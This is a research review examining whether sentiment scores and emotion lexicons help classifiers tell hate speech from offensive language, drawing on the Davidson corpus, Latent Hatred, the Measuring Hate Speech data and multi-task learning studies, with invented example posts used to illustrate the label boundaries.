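TextBlob's default method also relies on a word list, but it averages the values of the words it finds, while VADER adds them up. If an insult is worth -0.5 in TextBlob, a tweet with three such insults has the same polarity as a tweet with one, -0.5, whereas VADER scores the tweet with three lower. Averaging also means that a friendly adjective can cancel out an insult, however long the rest of the tweet is.

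TextBlob's word list consists mostly of adjectives, which suits product reviews, where people call things "good" or "awful", while VADER's includes slang, emoticons and many insults. Both tools give a score of 0 to a tweet with no listed words, so a 0 can mean that the tweet is neutral or that the tool's list doesn't cover the tweet's vocabulary.

### Two results on the same tweets

Wei and colleagues ran TextBlob on the corpus while exploring the data, before training any classifiers. Alve and colleagues used VADER to compare the classes and find out why sentiment scores had not improved their hate detection. They counted a tweet as negative if its compound score was below -0.05.

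| Class | TextBlob polarity | Average VADER score | Negative tweets (VADER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Negative | -0.35 | 66.8% |
| Offensive | About 0 | -0.29 | 65.1% |
| Neutral | About +0.08 | +0.09 | 24.9% |

The tools score hate as the most negative class and neutral as the most positive. With TextBlob, the offensive class falls between them, and Wei and colleagues concluded that polarity "could prove to be important information" for telling hate from the other two classes. With VADER, offensive tweets are almost as negative as hateful ones, and Alve and colleagues concluded that polarity is too coarse to separate the two.

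The VADER figures are the stronger evidence, partly because they are more complete. Wei and colleagues describe the hate class as negative without giving its average in the text. They also don't discuss how much scores vary within each class, so the classes could overlap almost completely even if their averages differ. Subjectivity didn't help separate hate from offensive tweets in their analysis, since it was about 0.4 for both, compared with 0.3 for neutral tweets.

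Alve and colleagues also show the full distribution of VADER scores, which is nearly the same for hateful and offensive tweets. The shares of negative tweets differ by only 1.7 percentage points, and with 1,430 hate tweets, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The gap of 0.06 between the average scores is probably real but too small to be useful. If scores within each class have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is a guess, a random hate tweet would score lower than a random offensive tweet about 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It would score lower than a random neutral tweet about 73% of the time.

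The cut-off of -0.05 is also easy to reach. It corresponds to a sum of -0.19, so one mildly negative word is enough if nothing positive offsets it. The percentages in the last column therefore mostly show how many tweets contain more negative vocabulary than positive, and are a poor measure of how hostile the tweets are.

#### Do the word lists explain the difference?

Differences between the two tools' word lists probably explain much of the gap between their scores for the offensive class. This class contains many common swear words and derogatory nouns for women, and VADER gives many of these words strongly negative values. TextBlob's list is made up largely of adjectives, so it is likely to miss many of them and score a tweet such as "that b**** took my seat" at or near 0. If this happened often enough, the class would average about 0 in TextBlob even though its tweets are rude.

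Averaging may add to the effect. People often swear in cheerful or joking tweets, where a positive adjective can outweigh any insults TextBlob recognises. Neither team ran both tools, so nobody has shown how much of the difference comes from the word lists and how much from the averaging. A researcher could test this by scoring the tweets with VADER's list and TextBlob's averaging, then with TextBlob's list and VADER's formula.

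If the word lists are the main cause, both results reflect vocabulary more than hostility. TextBlob would make the offensive class look too mild because it misses swear words. VADER could make it look too harsh because many swear words lower the score even when the author is joking with a friend. VADER's scores would then not show that readers find the two classes equally negative.

#### Words for anger and disgust

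Polarity might be too crude a measure, since hate could involve particular emotions, such as disgust. Alve and colleagues tested this with the NRC emotion lexicon, which links words to eight emotions and to positive and negative sentiment. They calculated the share of words in each class that the lexicon links to each emotion.

| Emotion | Hate | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Disgust | 4.7% | 6.6% |

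Offensive tweets contain nearly twice as many anger words as hateful ones, roughly one in 15 words compared with one in 29. They also contain more words for fear and sadness. A detector that took angry vocabulary as a sign of hate would therefore tend to mislabel offensive tweets as hateful.

Alve and colleagues attribute this to the profanity and insults that define the offensive class. That explanation fits the pattern across emotions, because the lexicon can link one word to several of them. A single very common insult could raise the figures for anger, disgust, fear and sadness together. It seems unlikely that people who use offensive language are really sadder than people who use hate speech.

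### How a tentative claim became a fact

Wei and colleagues suggested that polarity might help, but their paper doesn't test this. Their classifiers learned from the words of the tweets and did not use the polarity scores.

In *The Dark Side of AI Transformers*, Kumar (2026) quotes their sentence about hate having more negative polarity than the other two classes, then states, without their caution, that knowing the polarity "helps differentiate" hate from both. Kumar doesn't mention that the finding comes from one tool and one set of tweets. The paper's own experiments are about customer complaints, mostly to airlines, and don't test hate speech.

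Those experiments give a reason to doubt the claim. Kumar wrote 18 short complaints about a delayed flight, six each with negative, neutral and positive sentiment, and scored them with several tools. VADER classified 15 of them as neutral, while two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, classified all 18 as negative. The sample is tiny, but if the tools' results differ this much on short complaints, the average score one tool gives to the hate speech class can't be taken as a property of hate speech.

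The claim in the 2026 paper is based on the 2021 TextBlob comparison, so it is not a second piece of evidence. The VADER figures for the same tweets contradict the part about offensive language.

### What a negative score tells a moderator

If all we know about a tweet from the Davidson corpus is that VADER scores it as negative, the probability that it is hate speech depends on each class's size and its share of negative tweets. Multiplying the two gives the number of negative tweets in each class.

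| Class | Tweets | Share negative | Negative tweets | Share of all negative tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1,430 | 66.8% | 955 | 6.6% |
| Offensive | 19,190 | 65.1% | 12,493 | 86.2% |
| Neutral | 4,163 | 24.9% | 1,037 | 7.2% |
| All | 24,783 | 58.4% | 14,485 | 100% |

Seeing the score raises the moderator's estimate of the chance that the tweet is hate speech from 5.8% to 6.6% (955 / 14,485). The chance that the tweet is abusive rises much more, from 83% to 93%.

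The small increase in the chance of hate speech comes almost entirely from ruling out neutral tweets. If the moderator already knows that a tweet is abusive, the score raises the chance that it is hate speech only from 6.9% to 7.1%.

A negative score is also a poor first filter, although some systems use it as one. Keeping only the tweets with negative scores would remove 42% of this corpus, including about 475 of the 1,430 hate tweets, which no later step could recover.

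A better sentiment tool would face the same problem with class sizes. If it still marked 66.8% of hate tweets as negative but only 30% of offensive ones, it would flag 955 hate tweets, about 5,757 offensive tweets and 1,037 neutral tweets. The chance that a flagged tweet was hate would be 12%, twice the starting figure, but about seven in eight flags would still be wrong.

#### Why sentiment can look more useful than it is

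The result changes in a sample with more neutral posts. If a random sample of 100,000 tweets were 0.7% hateful, 6% offensive and 93.3% neutral, and each class were negative as often as in the Davidson corpus, about 470 hateful, 3,900 offensive and 23,200 neutral tweets would be negative. Hateful tweets would make up 1.7% of the negative tweets, compared with 0.7% of the whole sample. Hateful and offensive tweets together would make up 16%, compared with 6.7%.

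Negative sentiment now more than doubles the chance that a tweet is hateful, but the negative tweets still include more than eight offensive ones for every hateful one, about the same as before. A study that compares hate only with neutral posts could find a strong link with sentiment without showing whether sentiment helps separate hate from offensive language. Ordinary neutral tweets may also be negative less often than those in the Davidson corpus, which would make the link look even stronger.

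### When people rate the sentiment

Human raters can recognise a joke or a polite insult that a word list misses, so their ratings are a better test of whether hate speech is more negative than offensive language. For the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Kennedy and colleagues asked annotators to rate the sentiment of each comment on a five-level scale, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and to answer yes, no or unclear to whether it contained hate speech.

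Answers to the hate and sentiment questions are related. Kennedy and colleagues report positive correlations between all ten questions about a comment's content, ranging from 0.31 to 0.93. In the later paper on the corpus, Sachdeva and colleagues describe the hate question's correlations with all the others, including sentiment, as moderate.

The sentiment question has a correlation of 0.83 with the overall hate score, and the hate question has a correlation of 0.62. If the two answers were related only through that score, the correlation between them would be about 0.83 × 0.62, or 0.51. This is a rough estimate, and the real figure could be higher or lower, but it fits the description "moderate".

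The sentiment question correlates more strongly with the hate score than the hate question does, partly because its five levels carry more information than a yes-or-no answer. The sentiment answers also help determine the overall score, so some of the correlation is built in.

#### Negative long before hateful

In the Rasch model that produces the hate score, sentiment is the easiest of the ten questions, with a difficulty of -2.62. The hate question has a difficulty of 0.86, and the genocide question is the hardest at 3.11.

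The gap of 3.48 between sentiment and hate is large. If an average rater is equally likely to answer yes or no to the hate question for a comment, and the differences between neighbouring answers are ignored, the model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e<sup>-3.48</sup>), or 97%, that the rater chooses the more negative of two sentiment answers. If the two sentiment answers are equally likely instead, the probability of a yes to the hate question is only 3%.

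People rated nearly all the hate speech in this corpus as negative, but they also rated much other speech as negative, so negative sentiment alone does not prove that a post is hateful. VADER, by contrast, found no negative sentiment in a third of the Davidson hate tweets. The difference may come partly from the choice of posts, but a word list like VADER's also misses hostility that a reader would notice.

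None of this shows whether people find hate more negative than offence, because the corpus has no offensive class. It also has many supportive comments, which raters see as positive and not hateful. These strengthen the correlation between sentiment and hate but provide no evidence about ordinary insults. The wording of the hate question further blurs the boundary between hate and offence, because annotators are told to answer yes if a comment uses slurs or derogatory language towards any person, even someone outside the group the slur refers to.

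Sentiment ratings are also an imperfect standard. Sachdeva and colleagues found weak agreement on the sentiment question, and suggest that annotators may understand "sentiment" differently. One person may rate the author's mood while another rates the attitude towards the group, so the first would rate a furious defence of refugees as negative and the second would rate it as positive.

The public data would allow a more direct test. UC Berkeley D-Lab publishes the corpus with the individual ratings as well as the combined score. A researcher could take comments that already have sentiment ratings, have people sort them into hate, offensive and neutral, and compare the sentiment ratings of the three classes.

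Language models may not reproduce the human pattern. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the same ten questions to nine models and fitted a separate scale to their answers. The models ranked comments much as people did, with a correlation of 0.916, but the hate question was lower in the order of difficulty for models than for people. A relationship between sentiment and hate in model ratings therefore may not hold in human ratings.

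#### Recent comment datasets

Three datasets from 2025 also contain both sentiment and hate labels, but they differ in how much they can say about offence.

*Hate Speech and Sentiment of YouTube Video Comments* (2025) covers German comments on videos about the Israel-Palestine conflict. The researchers collected 19,047 comments from 13 videos, cleaned them and labelled them by hand. Their hate label is binary and includes vulgar and profane language, so it is closer to "abusive" than to hate in the three-class sense. If the comments labelled hate were more negative than the rest, swearing alone could explain the difference. The researchers removed emojis before labelling, although an emoji is sometimes the only sign that an insult is a joke. They also used GPT-4 to write extra comments for training the sentiment model.

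*Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to rate about 800,000 Icelandic blog comments on 25 tasks, including sentiment and hate speech. People then revised the labels of comments with high or low probabilities of showing each behaviour, producing 19,301 annotations for 12,232 comments, or about 1.6 per comment. Because these annotations are spread across 25 tasks, few comments are likely to have human-checked labels for both sentiment and hate speech. The selection also favours clear cases, so borderline comments, which matter most for separating hate from offence, are probably underrepresented.

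*Clicks, comments, consequences* (Weißmann, Philipp and colleagues, 2025) provides the dataset best suited to the question. Annotators labelled 7,500 German and English YouTube comments as positive, neutral or negative, and as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The labels are public, so anyone can count how many comments in each class the annotators labelled negative. However, the definition of hate is broad and includes attacks over political opinions and false allegations, which the Davidson definition doesn't mention.

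Weißmann and colleagues used these comments to train one model for sentiment and another for offence and hate, then applied both to about 40 million comments on 3,695 channels. Creators who were Black, Indigenous or people of colour received significantly more negative comments than others, but did not receive more comments that were offensive or hateful. A researcher who used negative sentiment as a stand-in for hate would have concluded that these creators received more hate speech.

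The models misclassify many comments, with a macro-F1 of 0.60 for sentiment and 0.69 for offence and hate. These errors may not be spread evenly across channels. The data also include only comments that were still publicly visible. If YouTube or the creators had deleted hateful comments more often than merely negative ones, the creators may have received more hate than the study could detect.

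## Posts whose sentiment does not match their label

A polarity score measures how negative a post's words are. It doesn't show who holds the negative attitude, who or what the target is, whether the target is a protected group, or whether the author means the words or is only quoting them. Any of these can change the label. The first three invented posts below differ only in their target, and the fourth quotes the third.

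| Post | Who holds the attitude | Target | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slugs are disgusting and I want them gone" | The author | Animals | Neutral |
| "My neighbours are disgusting and I want them gone" | The author | Particular people | Offensive |
| "People of that religion are disgusting and I want them gone" | The author | A protected group | Hate |
| "My uncle keeps saying 'people of that religion are disgusting and I want them gone'" | The uncle | A protected group | Neutral |

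A word list gives all four the same score if it has no values for words such as "slugs" and "uncle". A classifier that relied only on the score would give them all the same label, so it would get at least two wrong.

### Hate in mild or positive words

Implicit hate speech disparages a protected group, or someone in it, through coded or indirect language such as sarcasm and metaphor. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) studied it in tweets from prominent American hate groups. Three trained assistants sorted the implicit tweets into six main types. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column shows how often the team's best classifier mistook tweets of each type for harmless ones.

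| Type | Example | Share of implicit tweets | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | "Everyone gets a special month except white people" | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| Incitement, including praise of the group's own power | "Our people are strong and will rise again" | 20.0% | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | "Count your spoons when that foreign family comes to tea" | 17.9% | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | "Interesting that the nicest towns are the ones without them" | 13.6% | 12.3% |
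| Irony | "How lovely, another foreign family on our street" | 12.6% | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | "Enjoy your little mosque while it's still there" | 10.5% | 5.5% |

None of these examples needs a negative word, and most contain a positive one. The low miss rates in the last three rows may be misleading. Those types were rare at first, so ElSherief and colleagues added posts from other datasets and tweets that a classifier had picked out. They warn that the tweets may be easier to classify and that the posts from other datasets may give a model shortcuts.

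Only 3.2% of the hateful tweets in this corpus contain a swear word, compared with 69.8% in the Davidson corpus. Much of that gap comes from how the team selected the tweets. Before labelling began, they ran a version of the Davidson classifier and removed every tweet that it classified as offensive or that contained a listed swear word or Hatebase term. The corpus therefore can't be used to estimate how much hate is implicit, but it is a hard test for detectors that rely on vocabulary. Perspective reached an F1 of 55.2% on it and the Davidson classifier 43.8%, although the test is a little unfair to the Davidson classifier because a version of it was used to select the tweets. BERT, trained on the corpus, reached 70.4% at best. One phrase that still caused trouble was "I like him and he's white", where the hateful part is the implied link between the two statements.

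ElSherief and colleagues didn't measure polarity. In *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023) list "sentiment" as a property of 46% of the 1,238 implicit messages in their collection, but this isn't a polarity score. A linguist marked the property by hand where a message conveyed an attitude or judgment prompted by feeling. One such message is "Are you sure that Islam is a peaceful religion?" A reader notices the suspicion, but the most emotional word is "peaceful", so a word list would probably score the question as positive.

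The best model in that study had an F1 of 0.53 for implicit hate, while the highest score for explicit hate was 0.85. Messages with the sentiment mark made up 40% of the implicit messages that the model missed, a slightly smaller share than in the whole collection, so they were not especially hard to detect. The line between implicit and explicit hate is uncertain. Ocampo and colleagues included 617 tweets that *Latent Hatred* had labelled implicit, and relabelled 317 of them as explicit.

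#### Sexist compliments

Benevolent sexism expresses a limiting view of women in the form of praise or protection, as in "You drive really well for a girl". Jha and Mamidi (2017) found 712 different tweets of this kind for *When does a Compliment become Sexist?* by searching for phrases such as "smart for a girl". They took hostile sexist tweets and non-sexist tweets from an earlier dataset and scored all three groups with sentiment word lists.

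| Tweets | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent sexism | 83.1% | 2.8% | 14.2% |
| Hostile sexism | 3.1% | 86.5% | 10.5% |
| Not sexist | 7.3% | 15.7% | 76.9% |

The top row is partly circular, because a tweet had to be subjectively positive to count as benevolent. The figure for hostile tweets is better evidence, since other researchers had labelled those tweets simply as sexist. Even so, a filter that kept only negative tweets would discard 97% of the benevolent ones.

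Whether that would be a mistake depends on the definition of hate, since tone and label conflict only in a dataset whose definition covers condescension. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) treats sexism as a subset of hate speech and cites research in which benevolent sexism affected women's cognitive performance more than hostile sexism did. Davidson's workers were lenient even towards sexist insults, so they would probably have labelled many of these compliments neutral.

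*How is Your Mood When Writing Sexist tweets?* (Sharifirad, Matwin and Jafarpour, 2019) examines emotions as well as polarity. A classifier trained on tweets labelled for emotion predicted moderate or high joy for 248 of 260 indirectly sexist tweets, which Sharifirad and colleagues interpret as sarcasm. But it also predicted moderate or high joy for 115 of 123 physical harassment tweets, so it may have predicted joy too often. Its anger predictions distinguish the two categories better, with high anger for 119 of the physical harassment tweets and none of the indirectly sexist ones.

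#### Fear speech

Fear speech portrays a group as a threat, often without insulting it: "Their families are growing faster than ours, and soon we'll be guests in our own town." *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) describes the tone of fear speech as restrained and says that people who write it often present it as reasoned or cautionary.

*Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) studied messages about Muslims in Indian WhatsApp groups. *On the rise of fear speech in online social media* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) studied posts on Gab. Both teams used Perspective to score the texts' toxicity from 0 to 1.

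| Source of the fear speech | Fear speech | Hate speech | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 0.48 | 0.57 | Closer to fear speech than to hate |
| Gab | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The Gab comparison is more reliable than the WhatsApp one, in which the fear speech came from very long messages and the hate speech consisted of 155 posts from a different dataset. An average of 0.51 doesn't support the 2023 paper's description of fear speech as having "almost zero toxic content", but Perspective does barely distinguish fear speech from normal posts in this sample. The team used keywords associated with fear or hate to select all the posts, which may also have raised the average for the normal ones.

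Posts with low toxicity can still have negative sentiment. In the WhatsApp study, fear speech scored significantly higher than other messages on vocabulary for negative emotion, crime and aggression. A sentiment score might therefore pick up some fear speech that a toxicity detector misses, although it would also pick up ordinary crime reports. A hate lexicon designed for India did poorly at separating fear speech from other messages, with a macro-F1 of only 0.53.

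Fear speech matters to moderators because it can reach many people. On Gab, the users who posted the most fear speech had more followers than those who posted the most hate speech. But not all fear speech belongs in the hate class. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) gives the example of anti-smoking campaigns, which frighten people without showing hostility to any protected group. Even when the target is a protected group, people find the category hard to apply. The Gab annotators could label a post as fear speech, hate speech or both, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.30).

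### Negative posts that aren't hateful

Many negative posts are not hateful. "Dad died on Sunday and everything feels terrible" expresses grief, and "The new asylum law is cruel and stupid" criticises a policy. A woman may repeat a slur when reporting that a man shouted it at her, and someone who replies "Leave her alone, you disgusting racist" is defending her. Friends also greet each other with swear words that a lexicon scores as hostile.

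Researchers rarely publish separate sentiment scores for such posts, but the results from Jha and Mamidi show that they can make up a large share of negative tweets. Only 15.7% of the non-sexist tweets were negative, but the dataset had 7,129 unique non-sexist tweets and 2,254 unique hostile ones. If the percentages refer to tweets without duplicates, about 1,120 of some 3,090 negative tweets, or 36%, were not sexist.

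Assimakopoulos and colleagues give examples from Maltese news comments about migrants and LGBTIQ people. One comment insults another reader, one complains that church and state aren't separate, and one pushes back against hostility to migrants by pointing out that Maltese employers are willing to hire them illegally. All three are negative, but none attacks a protected minority.

Criticism of policy is the hardest of these cases. Ocampo and colleagues exclude criticism of immigration policy from hate speech, as Meta does. Assimakopoulos and colleagues discuss a comment which argues that Malta has no room to keep receiving "these people". Although the comment contains no insult and could pass as an opinion on immigration policy, they place it at the mild end of discriminatory speech because "these people" separates those who belong in the country from those who don't.

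Classifiers that learn from labelled posts also mislabel hostile posts as hate. *Divided by discipline?* (2024), a review of research on online sexism, describes a system that wrongly labelled aggressive remarks to one particular woman as sexist. Like the 2017 classifier, the *Latent Hatred* classifiers too often flagged harmless tweets that mentioned a group, in their case tweets with words such as "Jew" and "Black". They also associated all discussion of diversity with white grievance.

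Classifiers can mistake praise for hate speech. Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 was given the claim that women make much better music than most men and classified it as hateful. The claim is positive about women and at most mildly rude to men.

### Measuring the attitude towards a named target

One proposed fix is to measure the writer's attitude towards a particular target (a person, group or thing) instead of the tone of the whole post. Stance detection classifies whether the writer is for or against the target, while target-based sentiment analysis measures how positive or negative their opinion of it is. *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* (Plaza-del-Arco, Halat and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I am sick and tired of this stupid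 situation". The sentence has a negative tone, but its target is a situation, so it can't be hate speech against a group.

The table shows how much this information would help with posts like those above. The judgments are inferences from the wording of the posts.

| Post | Overall tone | Author's attitude | Does it settle the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new asylum law is cruel and stupid" | Negative | Against a law | Yes, because the target isn't a person or group |
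| "Happy birthday, you old bastard" | Mixed | For a friend | It rules out hate, but some datasets still count the swear word as offensive |
| "Leave her alone, you disgusting racist" | Negative | Against one person | It rules out hate, but the post may be offensive |
| "Their families are growing faster than ours, and soon we'll be guests in our own town" | Mild | Against a group | Mostly, if the dataset counts fear speech as hate |
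| "You drive really well for a girl" | Positive | Apparently for a woman | No |

Benevolent sexism remains a problem because the people who express it may sincerely feel positive about women. Assimakopoulos and colleagues designed a questionnaire in which annotators answer questions about a target only if they judge the attitude to be negative, so an annotator who took the remark about driving as a compliment would never reach the question about groups. Praise for an extremist would cause the same problem, because the attitude is positive and the hostility to the extremist's victims is unstated.

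A detector of this kind needs training data that records both the target and the attitude, and a rule for which groups count as protected. It often also needs the surrounding conversation. Ocampo and colleagues marked context as a factor in 49% of their implicit messages, and some messages attack a group without naming it. A post may also have several targets. In "I feel sorry for the refugees, but this government is useless", the author supports the refugees and opposes the government, so an average of the two attitudes would describe neither.

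People seem able to identify a comment's attitude and target reliably. In the small Maltese pilot, annotators agreed more about these than about how the comment expressed the attitude. Some comments remain ambiguous even to careful readers. One asks the authorities to let a Nigerian woman in Malta "unite with her daughter in Nigeria". The writer may want the daughter to come to Malta or the mother to leave.

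#### What the experiments have tested

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues trained BERT jointly to recognise abusive tweets and to predict sentiment, emotion and the type of target. Joint training raised F1 from 0.790 to 0.795 on a 2021 test set and from 0.78 to 0.80 on a 2019 test set. Recall for abusive tweets improved more, by three and six percentage points.

These gains provide little evidence about stance because the sentiment labels described the whole tweet, not the attitude towards a target. The target labels distinguished individuals from groups but did not show whether a group was protected, and the system put hate and offensive language in one class. Testing the fix would require scoring the attitude towards each named target, then checking whether the scores help to separate hate speech from offensive language.

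For each of 6,346 implicit tweets, ElSherief and colleagues had two annotators write down the target group and the implied message. The team then trained the language model GPT-2 to produce the same information and compared its answers with the closer of the two human answers. On BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording that goes up to 100, the model scored 83.9 for the target and 75.3 for the implied message.

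Even with scores that high, an answer worded like the annotators' can contain a serious error. In three of the six examples the team published, the model named a different target from the annotators. For one threatening tweet, it named white people, while the annotators named non-white people. In a stance detector, this mistake could make an attack on a minority look like an attack on the majority. The model's task was also easier than a real detector's, because every tweet it received was already known to be hateful.

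Sarcasm is another obstacle, because a writer's attitude can be the opposite of what the words express. To help a model find implicit hate, Cabrera and colleagues trained it on sarcastic Reddit comments before training it to detect hate. When they tested it only on implicit hate and harmless posts, precision rose by about 8% but recall fell by 7.4%. A larger share of the posts it flagged were hateful, but it missed more of the implicit hate.

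## Adding sentiment to a classifier

Developers have added sentiment to hate detectors in three ways. Some filter out every post that isn't negative before running the detector. Some add sentiment scores to the classifier's text features. Others use multi-task learning, in which one network is trained to predict both sentiment and hate. Most of the studies that report a gain tested whether sentiment helps separate abusive posts from neutral ones, or hate from everything else, and few tested whether it helps separate hate speech from offensive language.

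### How the three methods work

#### Filters

A filter that keeps only negative tweets is safe only if nearly all hate speech scores as negative, and a VADER filter would discard a third of the Davidson hate tweets. Alve and colleagues' weighted logistic regression finds 48.5% of the hate tweets without a filter. Adding the VADER filter before it would reduce recall to about 32% (0.668 × 48.5%), assuming the model does equally well on negative hate tweets and other hate tweets.

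Filtering by sentiment barely changes precision, which stays at a little over 40%. The filter removes about a third of the offensive tweets that the model wrongly flags as hate speech, from about 960 to 625, but it also removes about a third of the correct detections, from about 694 to 463. A filter does save computing time on a random stream of posts, because most are neutral and many would never reach the detector. But a builder who has the computing power to run the detector on every post has little reason to use one.

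*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes a Twitter corpus whose builders supplemented a random sample with tweets that both contained a Hatebase term and had negative sentiment. Abusive tweets in such a corpus will look more negative than abusive tweets in general, so it is poorly suited to testing whether sentiment helps a classifier.

#### Sentiment features

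Alve and colleagues gave their models five VADER sentiment scores per tweet: negative, neutral, positive, compound, and the absolute value of the compound score. They scaled these scores down to keep them from dominating the roughly 80,000 text features.

Adding sentiment scores to a classifier helps only if they contain information it can't already learn from the words. VADER's score is mostly a sum of fixed values for individual words, and a linear classifier already learns a weight for each word that suits the task. The lexicon can still help with words that are rare in the training data, and VADER's rules for negation and emphasis add a little more information. Sentiment features are therefore most likely to help when the training set is small or the abusive wording is varied.

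#### Multi-task learning

A multi-task network has shared layers that process the text and a separate output layer for each task. Training reduces a combined loss such as

*L* = *L*<sub>hate</sub> + *λL*<sub>sentiment</sub>,

where each term measures the errors on one task and *λ* sets how much the sentiment task counts. The two tasks can use different posts, which is the main attraction, because sentiment data is much easier to find than hate speech data. Once the network is trained, it needs no sentiment score to classify a new post.

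Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Multi-Task Learning with Active Learning for Arabic Offensive Speech Detection* that the method relies on the tasks being at least partly related. Their extra tasks were detecting vulgar and violent speech, not sentiment. But a related task can still be unsuitable. If the sentiment data labels both insults and hate as negative, the shared layers learn to represent them alike. That should help separate both from neutral posts, but it could make them harder to tell apart.

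### Separating abusive posts from neutral ones

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested multi-task learning on data from HASOC, a series of competitions on detecting hateful and offensive posts. Their models classified posts as abusive or not abusive. They trained one model with sentiment, emotion and target data together, and also tried adding each of these tasks alone. The combined model improved macro-F1 slightly, but the separate tests showed that little of this gain came from sentiment.

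| Extra training task | 2019 test set | 2021 development set | 2021 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BERT) | 0.777 | 0.798 | 0.790 |
| Sentiment | 0.780 | 0.795 | 0.792 |
| Emotion | 0.787 | 0.807 | 0.771 |
| Target | 0.788 | 0.809 | 0.785 |
| All three | 0.799 | 0.809 | 0.795 |

Adding sentiment alone raised or lowered the score by at most 0.003. Its gain of 0.002 on the 2021 test set corresponds to about three of the 1,281 tweets. Emotion data had larger effects, raising the score by 0.010 in 2019 but lowering it by 0.019 in the 2021 test.

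The 2019 results are also optimistic, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared six emotion datasets on the 2019 test set and kept the one that scored best there. The six scores ranged from 0.771 to 0.787, a wider range than the gain from adding emotion, and the lowest was below plain BERT's. The 2021 test is fairer because they had chosen the datasets beforehand. But the versions also differed in learning rate and number of training rounds, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference.

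The model trained on all three tasks also found more of the abusive tweets in both years. In 2019 this was a real improvement, since recall for the other tweets hardly changed. In 2021 the model found three more of every hundred abusive tweets, but average recall over the two classes stayed almost the same (0.783 and 0.784), so it must have wrongly flagged about three more of every hundred non-abusive tweets (their recall fell from about 0.68 to 0.65). Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues recommend the method for early warning systems, where missing abuse may be worse than a false alarm.

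Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues looked at tweets that plain BERT misclassified and the joint model classified correctly, and explained the corrections by the sentiment, emotion and target the joint model predicted. It isn't clear that the model used affect in the way they suggest. For one tweet, which calls someone dim and a habitual liar, the model predicted fear, which they consider wrong, yet it still classified the tweet correctly.

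#### Results on OLID

In *Leverage Fusion of Sentiment Features and Bert-based Approach to Improve Hate Speech*, Cheng (2022) took sentiment features from inside a network trained on Sentiment140, a set of 1.6 million tweets labelled for sentiment by their emoticons. Cheng combined these features with those of three classifiers and tested them on OLID's offensive and non-offensive tweets.

| Classifier | F1 without sentiment | F1 with sentiment |
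|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| Convolutional network | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| Recurrent network (BiLSTM) | 0.750 | 0.758 |

All three scores went up, and the weakest model gained most, as one would expect if stronger models already pick up sentiment from the text. But OLID's test set has only 860 tweets, so BERT's gain amounts to about two tweets. Cheng gives a single score for each version, and the BERT score without sentiment is the same as the competition winner's. If Cheng took that score from the winning team instead of doing a new run, the two BERT versions may differ in more than sentiment.

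Alve and colleagues found a larger effect on the same test set. VADER features raised macro-F1 by 2.8 points (p = 0.005) when a logistic regression sorted tweets into five classes: not offensive, untargeted, and three kinds of target. When the task was only to classify tweets as offensive or not, the score rose from 72.8% to 75.3% (p = 0.008). This is the best evidence that polarity can improve a detector, although it comes from a model without pretraining. The five runs used different training data but the same 860 test tweets, so the p-values don't account for chance in the selection of OLID's test set.

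Sentiment doesn't always help with this distinction, even when it differs sharply between the classes. In the Davidson corpus, neutral tweets are far less negative than abusive ones, but adding VADER to the weighted logistic regression changed F1 for the neutral class from 86.2% to 86.0%. The slurs and swear words that brought most tweets into that corpus probably already give the model all the information VADER could add.

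#### Emotion instead of polarity

In *Joint Modelling of Emotion and Abusive Language Detection* (2020), Rajamanickam, Mishra and colleagues built what they describe as the first model to learn to detect emotion and abuse together, and they report significant improvements in abuse detection across datasets. Unlike a polarity score, emotion labels can distinguish anger from sadness, and a network that learns them from whole posts can use context that a word list ignores. *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection using an Emotion-aware Shared Encoder* (2023) describes a similar design with a larger and more varied emotion dataset.

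These results are a good reason to try emotion data in an abuse detector. They don't show whether it would help separate hate speech from offensive language, since someone who swears at a bus driver may be just as angry as someone who attacks a religion.

### Separating hate from everything else

In *Hate Speech Detection based on Sentiment Knowledge Sharing*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) report some of the largest gains from sentiment. They used the Davidson corpus but merged its offensive and neutral classes. Their network learned from the words of each tweet, a marker for whether the tweet contained a term from a list of derogatory words, and a second dataset of tweets labelled positive or negative. They also tested the network on SemEval-2019 Task 5, a competition dataset of tweets about immigrants and women, labelled hateful or not.

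A year later, Brivio and Çöltekin (2022), in *[¬Re] Hate Speech Detection based on Sentiment Knowledge Sharing*, tried to reproduce the results with the published code. They trained every version ten times and averaged the scores.

| Version | Davidson weighted F1, original | Davidson weighted F1, repeated | SemEval macro-F1, original | SemEval macro-F1, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 94.0 | 94.1 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
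| Words and derogatory terms | 94.3 | 94.1 | 61.3 | 63.1 |
| Full model with the sentiment task | 96.3 | 93.6 | 65.2 | 60.9 |

The repeated scores are close to the original ones except in the last row, where adding sentiment lowers the score instead of raising it. The drop is small compared with the variation between runs on the Davidson corpus, but on the SemEval data it is about two points and probably real.

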